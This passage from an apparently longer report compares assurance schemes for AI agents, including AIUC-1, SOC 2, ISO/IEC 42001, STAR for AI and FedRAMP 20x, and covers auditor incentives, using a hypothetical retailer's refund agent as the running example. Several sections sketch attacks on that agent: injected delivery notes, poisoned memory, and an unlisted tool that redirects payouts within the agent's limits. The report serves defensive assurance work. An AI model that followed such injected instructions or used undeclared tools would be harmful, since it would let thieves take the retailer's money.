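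Management-system certificates cover the routines that will apply to the next agent the company deploys, and to agents that nobody thought of submitting for a test. If the retailer's staff set up a second agent, a working inventory and approval process should catch it, while a certificate for the refund agent alone would not help. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to check whether a supplier with AIUC-1 also holds ISO/IEC 42001.

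### STAR for AI

STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme. It uses the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue whose first edition, in July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Suppliers publish their results in the STAR Registry, which anyone can search.

At Level 1, the supplier answers a questionnaire that follows the matrix and publishes the answers. This has the weaknesses of any self-assessment, but publication adds some discipline because customers, competitors and former employees can read the answers. A detailed answer is also much more useful than a maturity level. If the retailer's platform vendor writes that customers can limit each agent's permissions, the retailer can log in and try it.

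Level 2 requires an outside audit. The Alliance publishes auditing guidelines with the matrix that suggest what an auditor should examine for each control. The auditor typically starts with the policy and then looks for evidence that the company applies it. For a control on access rights, that could mean comparing the refund agent's approved permissions with those in the live system. Because the guidelines leave the depth of testing to the auditor's judgement, one auditor might compare every permission and another might accept a screenshot.

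A buyer can't tell from the level alone how old the evidence is. The Alliance expects companies to renew Level 1 answers every year, while a Level 2 entry depends on how long the certificate or report behind it is valid. A buyer should open that document instead of relying on the registry entry.

This has become more important since the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies in the registry with an AIUC-1 certificate could add an "AIUC-1 AI Agent Trustmark" to their listing. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so one listing may combine a company's own answers, an audit of its management system and tests of one of its agents. The trustmark means that AIUC has issued a certificate. The Alliance is among the technical contributors to AIUC-1, but the trustmark does not mean that it has examined the agent.

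### AIUC-1, a certificate for one agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Fini, a software vendor, describes the scheme as certifying the agent as a product, whereas the other schemes cover the agent by assessing the organisation that builds it. This difference is the main reason to consider AIUC-1 for the refund agent.

The most detailed public account of the scheme is AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC attached the text of the standard as released on 15 July, which has 51 requirements in force across six domains.

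| Domain | Requirements | One that matters for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent leaks of credentials (A008) |
| B. Security | 10 | Have outsiders test resistance to prompt injection (B001) |
| C. Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment (C002) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does (E015) |
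| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks (F001) |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and supplemental ones that it "may" have. Some entire requirements are also optional, including human review of high-risk outputs (C007) and a way for users to pause or stop the agent (C009).

The requirements also depend on the agent. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the company and its auditor fill in a scoping questionnaire about the agent's capabilities, its architecture and the organisation's "ambition". An internal agent with little access to data must satisfy fewer controls than one that serves customers and reads their records. This is reasonable, but two certified agents may have met rather different requirements.

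AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is in places stricter than its own standard, AIUC-1. It recommended that every agent in a financial institution have a unique identity and that staff have a tested way to pause an agent. In AIUC-1, a unique identity for each agent is a "may", and C009, which covers pausing, is optional. AIUC is not contradicting itself, because a bank arguably needs more protection than a shop. But the retailer's agent also pays out money, so a careful retailer would include both measures.

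AIUC classifies the evidence for the requirements as legal, technical, operational or third-party. It introduced these labels in early 2026, when it also changed 26 requirements, according to *AIUC-1*, an online reference at ai-era.pages.dev. For the refund agent, the contract with the model's supplier would presumably be legal evidence, the cap in the payment system technical, the minutes of a quarterly review operational, and an outside tester's report third-party. A buyer can use the labels to see how much of a certificate's evidence comes from people other than the supplier.

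AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so the certificate's date matters too. CompliancePoint's list comes from an earlier release and has 49 requirements, without A008, on leaked credentials, or B010, on insecure code that agents write. An agent certified against that list could have passed without being checked against A008, even though a stolen key is one of the easiest ways to rob the retailer.

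### Who audits, who tests and who issues the certificate

AIUC said in July that auditors it has accredited assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. AIUC also sells insurance for agents, which gives it several interests in the outcome.

Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited, describes a four-step process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's staff first gather policies, technical documents and test procedures and look for gaps. They then help the company fill the gaps, for example by rewriting a policy or adding a technical safeguard. Next, AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections, tries to make it call tools unsafely, and tests it for data leaks and false statements. Finally, the accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

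Sensiba describes a larger role for the auditor, which works with the company from the start to define the scope, collect evidence and identify gaps. The auditor then sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The British standards and certification body BSI, in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, limits its part to the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. BSI's name beside an AIUC-1 certificate therefore does not mean that BSI tried to break into the agent.

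Schellman says most organisations complete the process in four to eight weeks, and CompliancePoint gives five to ten weeks for those that already have AI governance in place. This short timeline limits what a first certificate can establish. If AIUC finds in the first week that the retailer has no cap on refunds, and the retailer adds one in the third, the auditor can inspect the cap and AIUC can attack it, but nobody can yet know whether it will keep working during a November sale. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covering the payment system would provide better evidence on that question.

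The certificate is valid for twelve months, provided technical tests take place at least every three months. Six of the requirements call for regular tests by outsiders, covering adversarial attacks (B001), harmful outputs (C010), outputs outside the agent's purpose (C011), further risks that the customer defines (C012), false statements (D002) and tool calls (D004). For theft through the refund agent, B001 and D004 matter most, because an agent that never insults a customer or invents a returns policy may still be tricked into paying out money.

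The scheme's quarterly attack tests are its strongest feature, since SOC 2 and the two ISO/IEC standards don't require any. How much a passed test proves depends on how hard the testers tried. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

CFO Dive reported that KPMG had obtained AIUC-1 certification for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. It was the first such certificate for a Big Four accounting firm. It covers only that agent, and KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli said that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". aIQ Capture has little opportunity to give away money, so a buyer could learn almost nothing from its certificate about how a KPMG agent with access to payments would fare.

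### The refund agent under the tool-call requirements

In its submission, AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The relevant requirements are D003, on restricting tool calls, and D004, on having outsiders test them.

D003.1 covers which tools the agent may use and what it may do with them. The retailer would restrict the agent to two functions, looking up an order and issuing a refund, and software would check each request before carrying it out. It might check that the order exists, the retailer has not already refunded it, and the amount is no more than the customer paid. An auditor can inspect this configuration and ask to see the agent try and fail to change a customer's bank details.

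Where these checks run matters more than how many there are. A thief with the agent's key can bypass checks that run inside the agent's own software, but not checks that the payment system makes. D003.1 doesn't specify where the checks must run, so the auditor has to ask where they do.

D003.2 covers rate limits and transaction caps but sets no figures for them. Suppose the retailer allows refunds of up to $200 and no more than 20 an hour. An auditor will find both limits in place and working, but an attacker who controls the agent for a 48-hour weekend can still take $192,000. An additional limit of $3,000 a day would reduce the loss to $6,000. A company can satisfy D003.2 with either arrangement, and the difference will be noticed only if someone calculates the possible loss.

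To meet D003.3, the retailer must log the agent's tool calls and watch for attempts to go beyond its authority. Such a log would quickly reveal an attempted refund of $5,000. It would be much less help against the customer with 400 false claims for $199 each, all within the agent's authority. A periodic search for unusual patterns would probably find those claims, but AIUC-1 makes that search optional.

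D003.4, human approval for sensitive actions, is also supplemental. The retailer already has an employee who handles refunds above $200. The certificate covers this arrangement only if the retailer chose to include D003.4, though a customer might assume it's covered regardless. If the retailer didn't include it, the auditor has no reason to check whether the employee reads the requests before approving them.

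The four D003 controls produce evidence about how the retailer configures and monitors its agent. D004.1 adds a test, repeated at least every three months, in which the tester tries to make the agent perform unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and take decisions outside its purpose. For the refund agent, one obvious attempt is a delivery note claiming that head office has approved a $5,000 refund.

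The tester uses the company's "risk taxonomy", a list of what could go wrong that the company itself writes under C001, to choose what to try. If the retailer's list mentions refunds above the limit but not false claims below it, the tester may spend the whole session on large refunds and report, correctly, that none succeeded. Gaps in the retailer's list can therefore weaken the testing, which is meant to check more than documents. A good tester will read the list critically and add to it.

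D004 doesn't set a pass mark either. AIUC's July text requires qualified testers, quarterly tests, and records of the results and the company's response, but it doesn't limit the share of attacks that may succeed. AIUC recommends that an assessment report record the acceptance criteria, findings, any retest results and the remaining risk. It rightly leaves the institution that uses the agent to decide whether that risk is acceptable, but a buyer needs the test results as well as the certificate to make that decision.

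### Where a document is enough

As worded, at least 13 of the 51 requirements in the July release call for little more than documents. The retailer can meet A002 by publishing a policy on who owns the agent's outputs, and C001 by writing its list of risks. For E001, E002 and E003, it needs plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and false statements. For E005, E011 and E012, it records how it stores data, where it processes data and which laws apply. E017, which is optional, calls for documentation of the AI system.

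The remaining four are more surprising. A004 requires companies to prevent leaks of trade secrets and confidential information. The only "should" under it is guidance for users, such as telling employees not to type trade secrets into the system, although its title suggests a technical barrier. Software that detects confidential information in the agent's outputs is a "may". Under A007, which covers infringement of other people's intellectual property, a company can rely on its model supplier's protections and document them.

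The other two are F001 and F002, which make up the Society domain. They cover the misuse of an agent for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a company may "implement or document" its guardrails. The main evidence is the model developer's own test results. This seems reasonable for a shop's refund agent, since the retailer can hardly test for weapons knowledge better than the developer can. But someone buying a refund agent should not be impressed that its certificate mentions protection against catastrophic misuse.

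Several other requirements call for records of things that happened. E004 requires the retailer to show who approved changes to the agent, and E006 requires it to show how it checked the model's supplier. Such records are somewhat better evidence than a plan, which may never be carried out. A year of dated approvals is harder to invent, though an approval may still be careless.

Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in domains C and F and advises buyers to look at the specific tests behind them. The July wording supports this warning for F. In C, the warning applies to the list of risks, but other requirements call for filters, tests before deployment and quarterly test attacks by outsiders. Most of the paperwork is in E, the largest domain. A retailer with a failure plan knows whom to call and will lose less money when something goes wrong, but the plan doesn't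 make the agent harder to fool.

The requirements that matter most for the refund agent are mostly the less bureaucratic ones. D003.1 and D003.2 require restrictions that work in software. B006 requires the company to confine the agent to authorised systems and to raise an alert when it tries to leave them. An auditor could still accept a screenshot or a written procedure as evidence for any of these. A customer would not learn this from the certificate but should find it in the auditor's report.

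### The partnership between the AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026, the AICPA, the body behind SOC 2, and AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, partnered on a new certification. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (19 October 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents.

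A SOC 2 Type 2 examination can show that the retailer's payment system enforced its limits for a year and that nobody changed them without approval. AIUC-1 adds test attacks on the agent that sends requests to that system. A payment company would learn much more from both results than from either alone, provided that both cover the same system. But the partners share an interest in selling the combination, and their claim that it is first and comprehensive is marketing. Neither scheme requires the retailer to set a sensible daily limit.

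The AICPA writes criteria and standards for accountants but doesn't audit companies, and only a licensed accounting firm can sign a SOC 2 report. AIUC-1 auditors need AIUC's accreditation but don't have to be accountants, as BSI's role shows. A firm with both qualifications could examine both sets of controls in one engagement. For example, Sensiba, an accounting firm, became a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor in November (Sensiba, 2026).

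A combined engagement would not by itself change who attacks the agent or who issues the certificate. In the arrangement AIUC described in July, three months before the partnership, AIUC did both. A buyer who receives the combined product should therefore ask which firm signed the SOC 2 report, who carried out the attacks and who issued the AIUC-1 certificate, because the AICPA's name on the cover doesn't identify any of them.

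### The schemes against the four claims

The table compares what a buyer can learn about the refund agent from each scheme, assuming the company included the agent in the assessment.

| Scheme | Documentation | Design effectiveness | Operating effectiveness | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Yes, in the company's description | Yes, on one date | No | No attack required |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Yes, in the company's description | Yes | Yes, over a stated period, largely from samples | No attack required |
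| ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes, for security management | Partly, through the company's choice of controls for its risks | Partly, from samples of records at yearly audits | No attack required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, for AI management | Partly, through the company's choice of controls for its risks | Partly, from samples of records at yearly audits | No attack required |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company's own answers | The company's own answers | The company's own answers | No outside evidence |
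| STAR for AI Level 2 | Yes | Depends on the audit behind the listing | Depends on the audit behind the listing | Little, unless the supplier adds test results |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, for one agent | Yes, for the controls that apply | Partly, since a first audit may have only weeks of records | Partly, from attacks at least every three months, with no pass mark in the July text |

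## Setting the boundary of the assessment and keeping it current

An assessor examines only what lies inside the agreed scope, and the company under assessment usually proposes that scope. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The company therefore decides which of its programs count as agents, which of them to submit, and which tools and data flows to include. The scope has to describe the agent precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the agent now running is the one the assessor examined. A scope that reads only "the refund agent" does not allow that check.

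### Drawing the boundary

AIUC's July submission to the Financial Stability Board lists the parts of a deployment that an assessment may need to cover. For the retailer's agent, the entries could look like this.

| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, its safety settings, and whether the supplier can update it without notice |
| Instructions | The full text, with a version number and date |
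| Material it reads | Orders, delivery notes and customers' emails |
| Tools | Look up an order; issue a refund |
| Credentials | One login to the payment system, which can only issue refunds, and its named owner |
| Memory | A short note on each customer, kept between conversations |
| Connected systems | The order database, the mailbox and the payment system |
| Sub-agents (agents to which it hands part of a task) | One that translates foreign emails and has no tools |
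| Human approvals | An employee decides on refunds above $200 |
| Limits | $200 per refund and $3,000 per day, both enforced by the payment system |

An engineer who fills in such a table from memory will probably forget something. Starting from the live system is safer: list everything the agent's credentials can open, then every place where an outsider can write text that the agent will read. The second list would include the delivery-notes field, which is easy to miss because another team runs the order system. The memory entry also matters because text that an attacker plants in a customer's note in March could still influence the agent in June.

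The assessment should also leave some systems out. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, provides a good test. A provider must include whatever is likely to handle the government's data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For refunds, the assessment would include anything that handles a payment or could change its recipient or amount. It could leave out the system that stores product photographs, unless the agent reads text from that system.

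AIUC also recommends recording an approved "operating envelope", which is the set of tasks, users, data, tools, limits, approvals and monitoring conditions under which a company has agreed to let the agent run. For the retailer, this might be refunds to private customers on orders less than 90 days old, within the two limits. Recording the envelope is useful because a deployment can move outside it without any technical change. If the retailer starts selling to wholesalers whose orders run to $20,000, the software stays the same, but nobody has considered whether the agent should handle those customers.

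### A tool outside the boundary

Suppose the assessor examines the agent with its two listed tools. The payment system sends each refund to the account in the customer's record, and neither tool can alter that record. The testers fail to get money to anyone except the customer who paid, so the retailer receives its certificate. The payment company reads the certificate and lets the agent move money.

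The agent also has a third tool. Customer-service staff asked for a way to correct misspelt addresses, so an engineer connected the agent to the customer records. Everyone thought of this as an address tool and nobody mentioned it to the assessor, but it can also change a customer's payout account. A thief persuades the agent to "correct" 20 customers' records and then refund $150 on each of their orders. He collects $3,000 on the first day without exceeding either limit.

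The certificate is accurate but useless to the payment company, which wanted to know whether refunds could go to a stranger. The answer depended on the missing tool. Comparing the certificate's list of tools with the agent's live permissions would have exposed the gap in minutes, but the company can do this only if the certificate includes such a list.

### Why a sound model or supplier is not enough

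The retailer might offer the payment company the underlying model's test results or the platform vendor's certificates instead of an assessment of its own agent. According to AIUC, an assessment of the model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled".

Suppose a model's developer finds that 1 in 100 prompt injections succeeds, and two shops use the model for refunds. A thief who makes 100 independent attempts at either shop has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the shop's payment system refuses anything above $200, one success earns him at most $200. At a shop with no limit, it might earn him $5,000. The developer's result is the same for both shops, even though the possible losses differ. In practice, the success rates would also differ, since each shop adds its own instructions and filters.

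A vendor's certificates have the same weakness. Even if the vendor protects its platform well, the retailer can still give its agent an administrator's login. AIUC therefore proposed that the Financial Stability Board treat providers' certificates and model documentation as inputs to a customer's checks, with a separate review of the agent as the customer has configured it.

AIUC sells certificates for individual agents, so it would gain if financial regulators adopted this view. It disclosed that interest, didn't ask for a particular scheme, and accepted that bank staff independent of the developers could do the review. It offered an argument but no data on how often well-certified models end up in badly configured deployments. The argument doesn't depend on trusting AIUC, though, and it limits what AIUC can sell. If the platform vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate for a standard refund agent,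 the retailer that adds a tool to that agent still has to check the result.

Evidence from suppliers is still necessary because the retailer cannot see how the developer trained the model or which of the vendor's employees can read its data. AIUC wants suppliers to disclose this information in a consistent form, announce changes, and take part in audits whose results many customers can share.

### Excluded suppliers and duties left to the customer

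A SOC 2 audit report can cover an important supplier by the "inclusive" method, in which the auditor also examines the supplier's relevant controls, or exclude those controls by the "carve-out" method. Carve-outs are much more common because few suppliers want every customer's auditor on their premises. A carve-out report describes the supplier's service and lists the controls that the company assumes the supplier operates.

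It also lists "complementary user entity controls", duties the company assumes its customers perform. The platform vendor might assume that customers restrict each agent's permissions, replace keys regularly and close the accounts of departing staff. The auditor's favourable opinion depends on customers performing these duties, but the auditor does not check that they do.

Each of these exclusions is reasonable on its own, but together they can leave a risk that nobody is responsible for. The retailer's report might exclude the platform vendor on the assumption that the vendor filters malicious text. The vendor's report might exclude the model's developer on the assumption that customers limit what a deceived agent can do. All the reports could be favourable even though nobody filters the text or limits the agent. To find such a gap, the payment company has to look for the document or named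 person that covers each assumption in the retailer's report. If it finds neither, the assumption is an untested control.

FedRAMP makes exclusions somewhat easier to see. A provider must record how it uses each outside service within the boundary, why it needs the service, and how it reduces the possible harm. Since 2 November 2026, product pages in FedRAMP's public marketplace have shown these services and marked which ones FedRAMP has certified, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). However, the programme does not cover software that a provider supplies for installation on an agency's own machines but does not fully manage. The certificate for a cloud AI service may therefore not cover a companion program that employees install on their laptops.

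### Which changes call for a new look

A correct boundary goes out of date when the deployment changes. AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier conclusion. The table adapts AIUC's list of triggers to the refund agent and adds a check for each.

| Change | Example at the retailer | What to check again |
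|---|---|---|
| Model, version or safety settings | The supplier retires the old version | Repeat the attack tests |
| Instructions or material the agent reads | The agent starts reading product reviews | Injections through the new text |
| Tools or connected systems | The agent can now send gift cards | Permissions, limits and attacks on the new tool |
| Credentials, spending authority or approval thresholds | The refund limit rises | The largest possible loss |
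| Memory, autonomy or delegation | The agent passes some cases to another agent | Whether the second agent has wider permissions |
| Monitoring or human oversight | The employee who approved large refunds leaves | Whether anyone still reads the requests |
| Hosting or an important supplier | The platform vendor changes its cloud host | Exclusions and customer duties |
| Scale, customers or purpose | The retailer takes on wholesalers | The whole operating envelope |
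| An incident, near miss or new threat | Another shop loses money to a new trick | Whether the trick works here |

The last trigger is the easiest to overlook because nothing in the retailer's own systems has changed. An agent that resisted every known attack in January may be vulnerable in May to an attack published in April.

A full assessment after every change would be too expensive, and it would tempt staff to postpone security updates or call them trivial. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment where the company can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the deployment. If a change takes the agent outside its envelope, the company should reconsider its decision to deploy before the wider use begins.

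### One year at the retailer

Suppose the retailer receives an annual certificate on 15 January. Testers attack the agent again on 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, which meets AIUC-1's minimum of one round every three months. The retailer also runs an hourly script that compares the live configuration with the approved one. During the year, the retailer makes three changes.

| Date | Change | Days to next quarterly test | Days to next annual audit | What the hourly script detects |
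|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | A cheaper model replaces the assessed one | 34 | 309 | A different version name |
| 20 May | The agent gains a tool for sending gift cards | 56 | 240 | A tool missing from the approved list |
| 1 August | The refund limit rises from $200 to $500, and the daily total from $3,000 to $10,000 | 75 | 167 | Two altered numbers |

From 12 March, the certificate describes an agent the retailer no longer runs. The script detects the new model within an hour but cannot show whether it is easier to fool, and it would detect nothing if the supplier changed the model's behaviour without changing its name. The testers could discover the difference in April, but in July they might still miss the gift cards if they work from the list of tools the retailer gave them in January.

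Assessing the August change mainly requires recalculating possible losses, rather than running another attack. A thief who controls the agent over an unwatched weekend could previously take $6,000 in refunds and can now take $20,000. The thief could also take gift cards, which the daily total doesn't cover because they don't pass through the payment system. The retailer should also reconsider risks it accepted under the old limit. For example, if testers had found in April that the new model sometimes accepted a false claim, the retailer might sensibly have tolerated a $200 mistake, but the same mistake could now lose it $500.

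More frequent checks therefore can't fully replace slower ones. The script reliably detects changed settings, while the testers find out whether the agent can be fooled, and the annual auditor has time to ask whether the limits make sense and whether the boundary is still right. If the retailer could make only one improvement, it should have the script's alerts block a change until a named person has approved it and arranged the appropriate test, because the gift-card tool went untested for at least eight weeks while the retailer waited for the next scheduled test.

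### FedRAMP 20x and machine-checked indicators

The US government is testing continuous checks on a large scale. Under FedRAMP's older process, Rev5, a cloud provider writes a security plan that often exceeds 800 or even 1,000 pages, and an independent assessor audits the controls in it. Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*, describes this process as slow, expensive and prone to leaving documents that don't match the system.

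The paperwork also didn't guarantee an informed decision. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that reviewers in late 2024 found so little proper documentation for a Microsoft government cloud that they lacked confidence in its overall security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway. Better evidence would have helped the reviewers, but no evidence format can stop a programme from approving products its own experts can't vouch for.

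FedRAMP announced the alternative, 20x, in March 2025. It replaces most of the narrative with a machine-readable file and a set of "Key Security Indicators", short statements of security outcomes. One indicator in the first pilot covered limits on traffic into and out of every part of a service. The provider writes programs that check each indicator repeatedly and record the result.

For Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods for each indicator. The application must show the state of the service based on a check the provider made within the previous seven days, and an outside assessor must have finished an assessment within the previous three months. Outside assessors then reassess all the indicators at least once a year.

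FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) also separates two kinds of evidence. A provider must show that its firewall rules are in place, and then that the firewall blocks traffic. A retailer could do the same for its refund agent, even though the agent is not a candidate for FedRAMP. One program would read the refund limit in the payment system every hour, and another would request a $201 refund in a test copy of the system and confirm that it is refused. The second check would catch a limit that appears on the settings page but isn't enforced.

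FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) is more specific about changes than AIUC's list. Routine maintenance needs no notice. An "adaptive" change, such as adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services, requires notice within 10 business days after completion. A "transformative" change, such as a new AI capability that affects government data in a different way, requires notice at least 30 business days before it starts. These categories suit cloud services that store data better than they suit agents that spend money. None of the published examples resembles a higher spending limit, so a provider could plausibly treat the retailer's August change as routine.

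### Results and status in late 2026

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete applications and says unexpected demand limited the programme to 13 completed reviews. The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, tested the method at the moderate level. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says providers had to automate the checks for at least 70% of the indicators. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying applications. By 27 April it had authorised the first group, which was limited to three providers, and six other providers (FedRAMP, 2026).

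Teuscher, who led several applications in the first pilot, needed only one or two full-time engineers, helped by AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. He had previously worked for a company that sells compliance software, and he gives no measured comparison with Rev5. He makes a good case that the process can be cheaper, but he doesn't show that the certified services are harder to attack.

FedRAMP opened 20x beyond the pilots in summer 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by 3 November there was one full Class C certificate, held by the AI company Perplexity, and seven full Class A certificates. Class A is an entry level that relies on an assessment under another framework, such as SOC 2 Type 2. There were no full certificates in Class B or in Class D, the highest level. Another 12 products had pilot certificates in Class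 B, and more than a dozen, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had them in Class C. Nearly 100 products had begun the process.

FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under the older process, Rev5, on 11 June 2027, according to its June announcement *Propelling Change* (2026). The government therefore committed itself to the new method before it had issued any full 20x certificates. The results published so far concern speed, cost and participation. FedRAMP admits that it lacks the data to show properly even how widely agencies use the pilot products.

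### What the indicators leave out

Coalfire, a security assessment firm, objected early on that automation might favour whatever is easy to quantify. Its *FedRAMP 20x and the Automation of Arrested Development* calls automation that doesn't measurably reduce risk "just fast bureaucracy". Coalfire also asks how an agency can "validate the validation", and who is to blame when a service passes a faulty check and is then breached. These are fair questions, though Coalfire earns money from human assessors and so has reason to dislike their replacement.

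The programme has answered part of the criticism by telling assessors to examine the provider's measuring programs as well as its security. The number of indicators is a poor guide to how demanding the scheme is. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records a cut from 60 to 46 in the May preview of the rules, but ten of the 14 dropped indicators moved into the ordinary rules, four on training became one, and another, on login security, merged into a neighbouring indicator. More than 150 other rules also apply.

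Security training is still hard to assess. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) asks providers to persistently review whether their training is effective, and each provider chooses its own measure. A program can easily count the employees who finished a course, while finding out whether they would recognise a fraudulent request takes more work. A careful assessor will reject a bare count of completions, but after the second pilot FedRAMP reported that assessors were unsure how deep and how broad their testing should be.

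The retailer would face the same temptation. Its hourly check of the refund limit would record no failure during a run of false $199 claims. The limit is easy to check because it is a number in a settings file. Whether the agent accepts false claims is much harder to measure automatically, and a company that reports only its automated results will leave it out.

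## Choosing, paying and supervising the assessor

Under SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor and can switch to another next time, so an assessor who fails a client may lose next year's fee. The buyer, who relies on the result, usually has no say in the choice of assessor. This arrangement is called "issuer-pays", a term from credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it.

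This can do damage even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose the retailer's auditor isn't sure whether a screenshot is good enough evidence of the refund limit. If she accepts it, the job is finished. If she asks to watch the payment system refuse a $201 refund, she annoys the client and works an extra afternoon for the same fee. She will face dozens of such choices in one assessment, each time with the same reasons to choose the easier option.

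Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

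### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues went further and changed pollution auditors' incentives in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

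The system had respectable safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

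The sample consisted of all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
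- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors routinely filed false reports. For particulates from boiler chimneys, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and 73% as just under it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the colleges took their own measurements, 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that to roughly 5%.

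Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The same firms became more truthful when the incentives changed, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its responses to pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those to plants that exceeded the limit by less than half.

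The result on pollution is less certain than the one on reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of it, and the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

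Random assignment, backchecks and adequate fees work better together. A backcheck does less to deter a false report if auditors can still win clients with a reputation for leniency, and assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

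### What carries over to software

Duflo and colleagues believe that this conflict of interest exists in all third-party audit markets, and in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. They also warn that their results may not hold in other industries. The finding most applicable to AI agents is probably that the old safeguards failed. Gujarat already had licensed auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of a ban, yet nearly a third of the readings were still falsely reported as compliant. Accreditation and a change of assessor every few years should therefore give a buyer little comfort.

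Backchecks would work well for part of a software audit. A second assessor can repeat the $201 test refund, much as a second laboratory can sample the same chimney. The checks needn't be numerous. If an assessor fakes ten assessments in a year and somebody rechecks a random one in five of all assessments, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the fakes will be rechecked.

Attack tests are harder to recheck. Two honest testers can attack the same agent and get different results because only one thought of the delivery-notes field. The retailer may also have changed the agent in the ten days between the tests. A bonus for agreeing with the second tester would encourage everyone to run the same familiar attacks. It would be better to check whether the first tester ran the reported attacks and whether they still produce the same results.

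The other big difference is that Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, so factories had reason to fear an honest report. No authority will close the retailer's refund desk after an unfavorable assessment, so the pressure has to come from buyers. If the payment company accepts any certificate without reading the findings, making them more truthful will change very little.

Random assignment every year may also work poorly for software. An assessor needs time to learn how a client's systems fit together, and the client would pay for that time again with each new assessor. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where such costs are high. The payment company could arrange this without a regulator by choosing an assessor for the retailer for three years, at a fee fixed in advance, and sending a second firm to recheck a few results without notice.

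### AIUC's several roles

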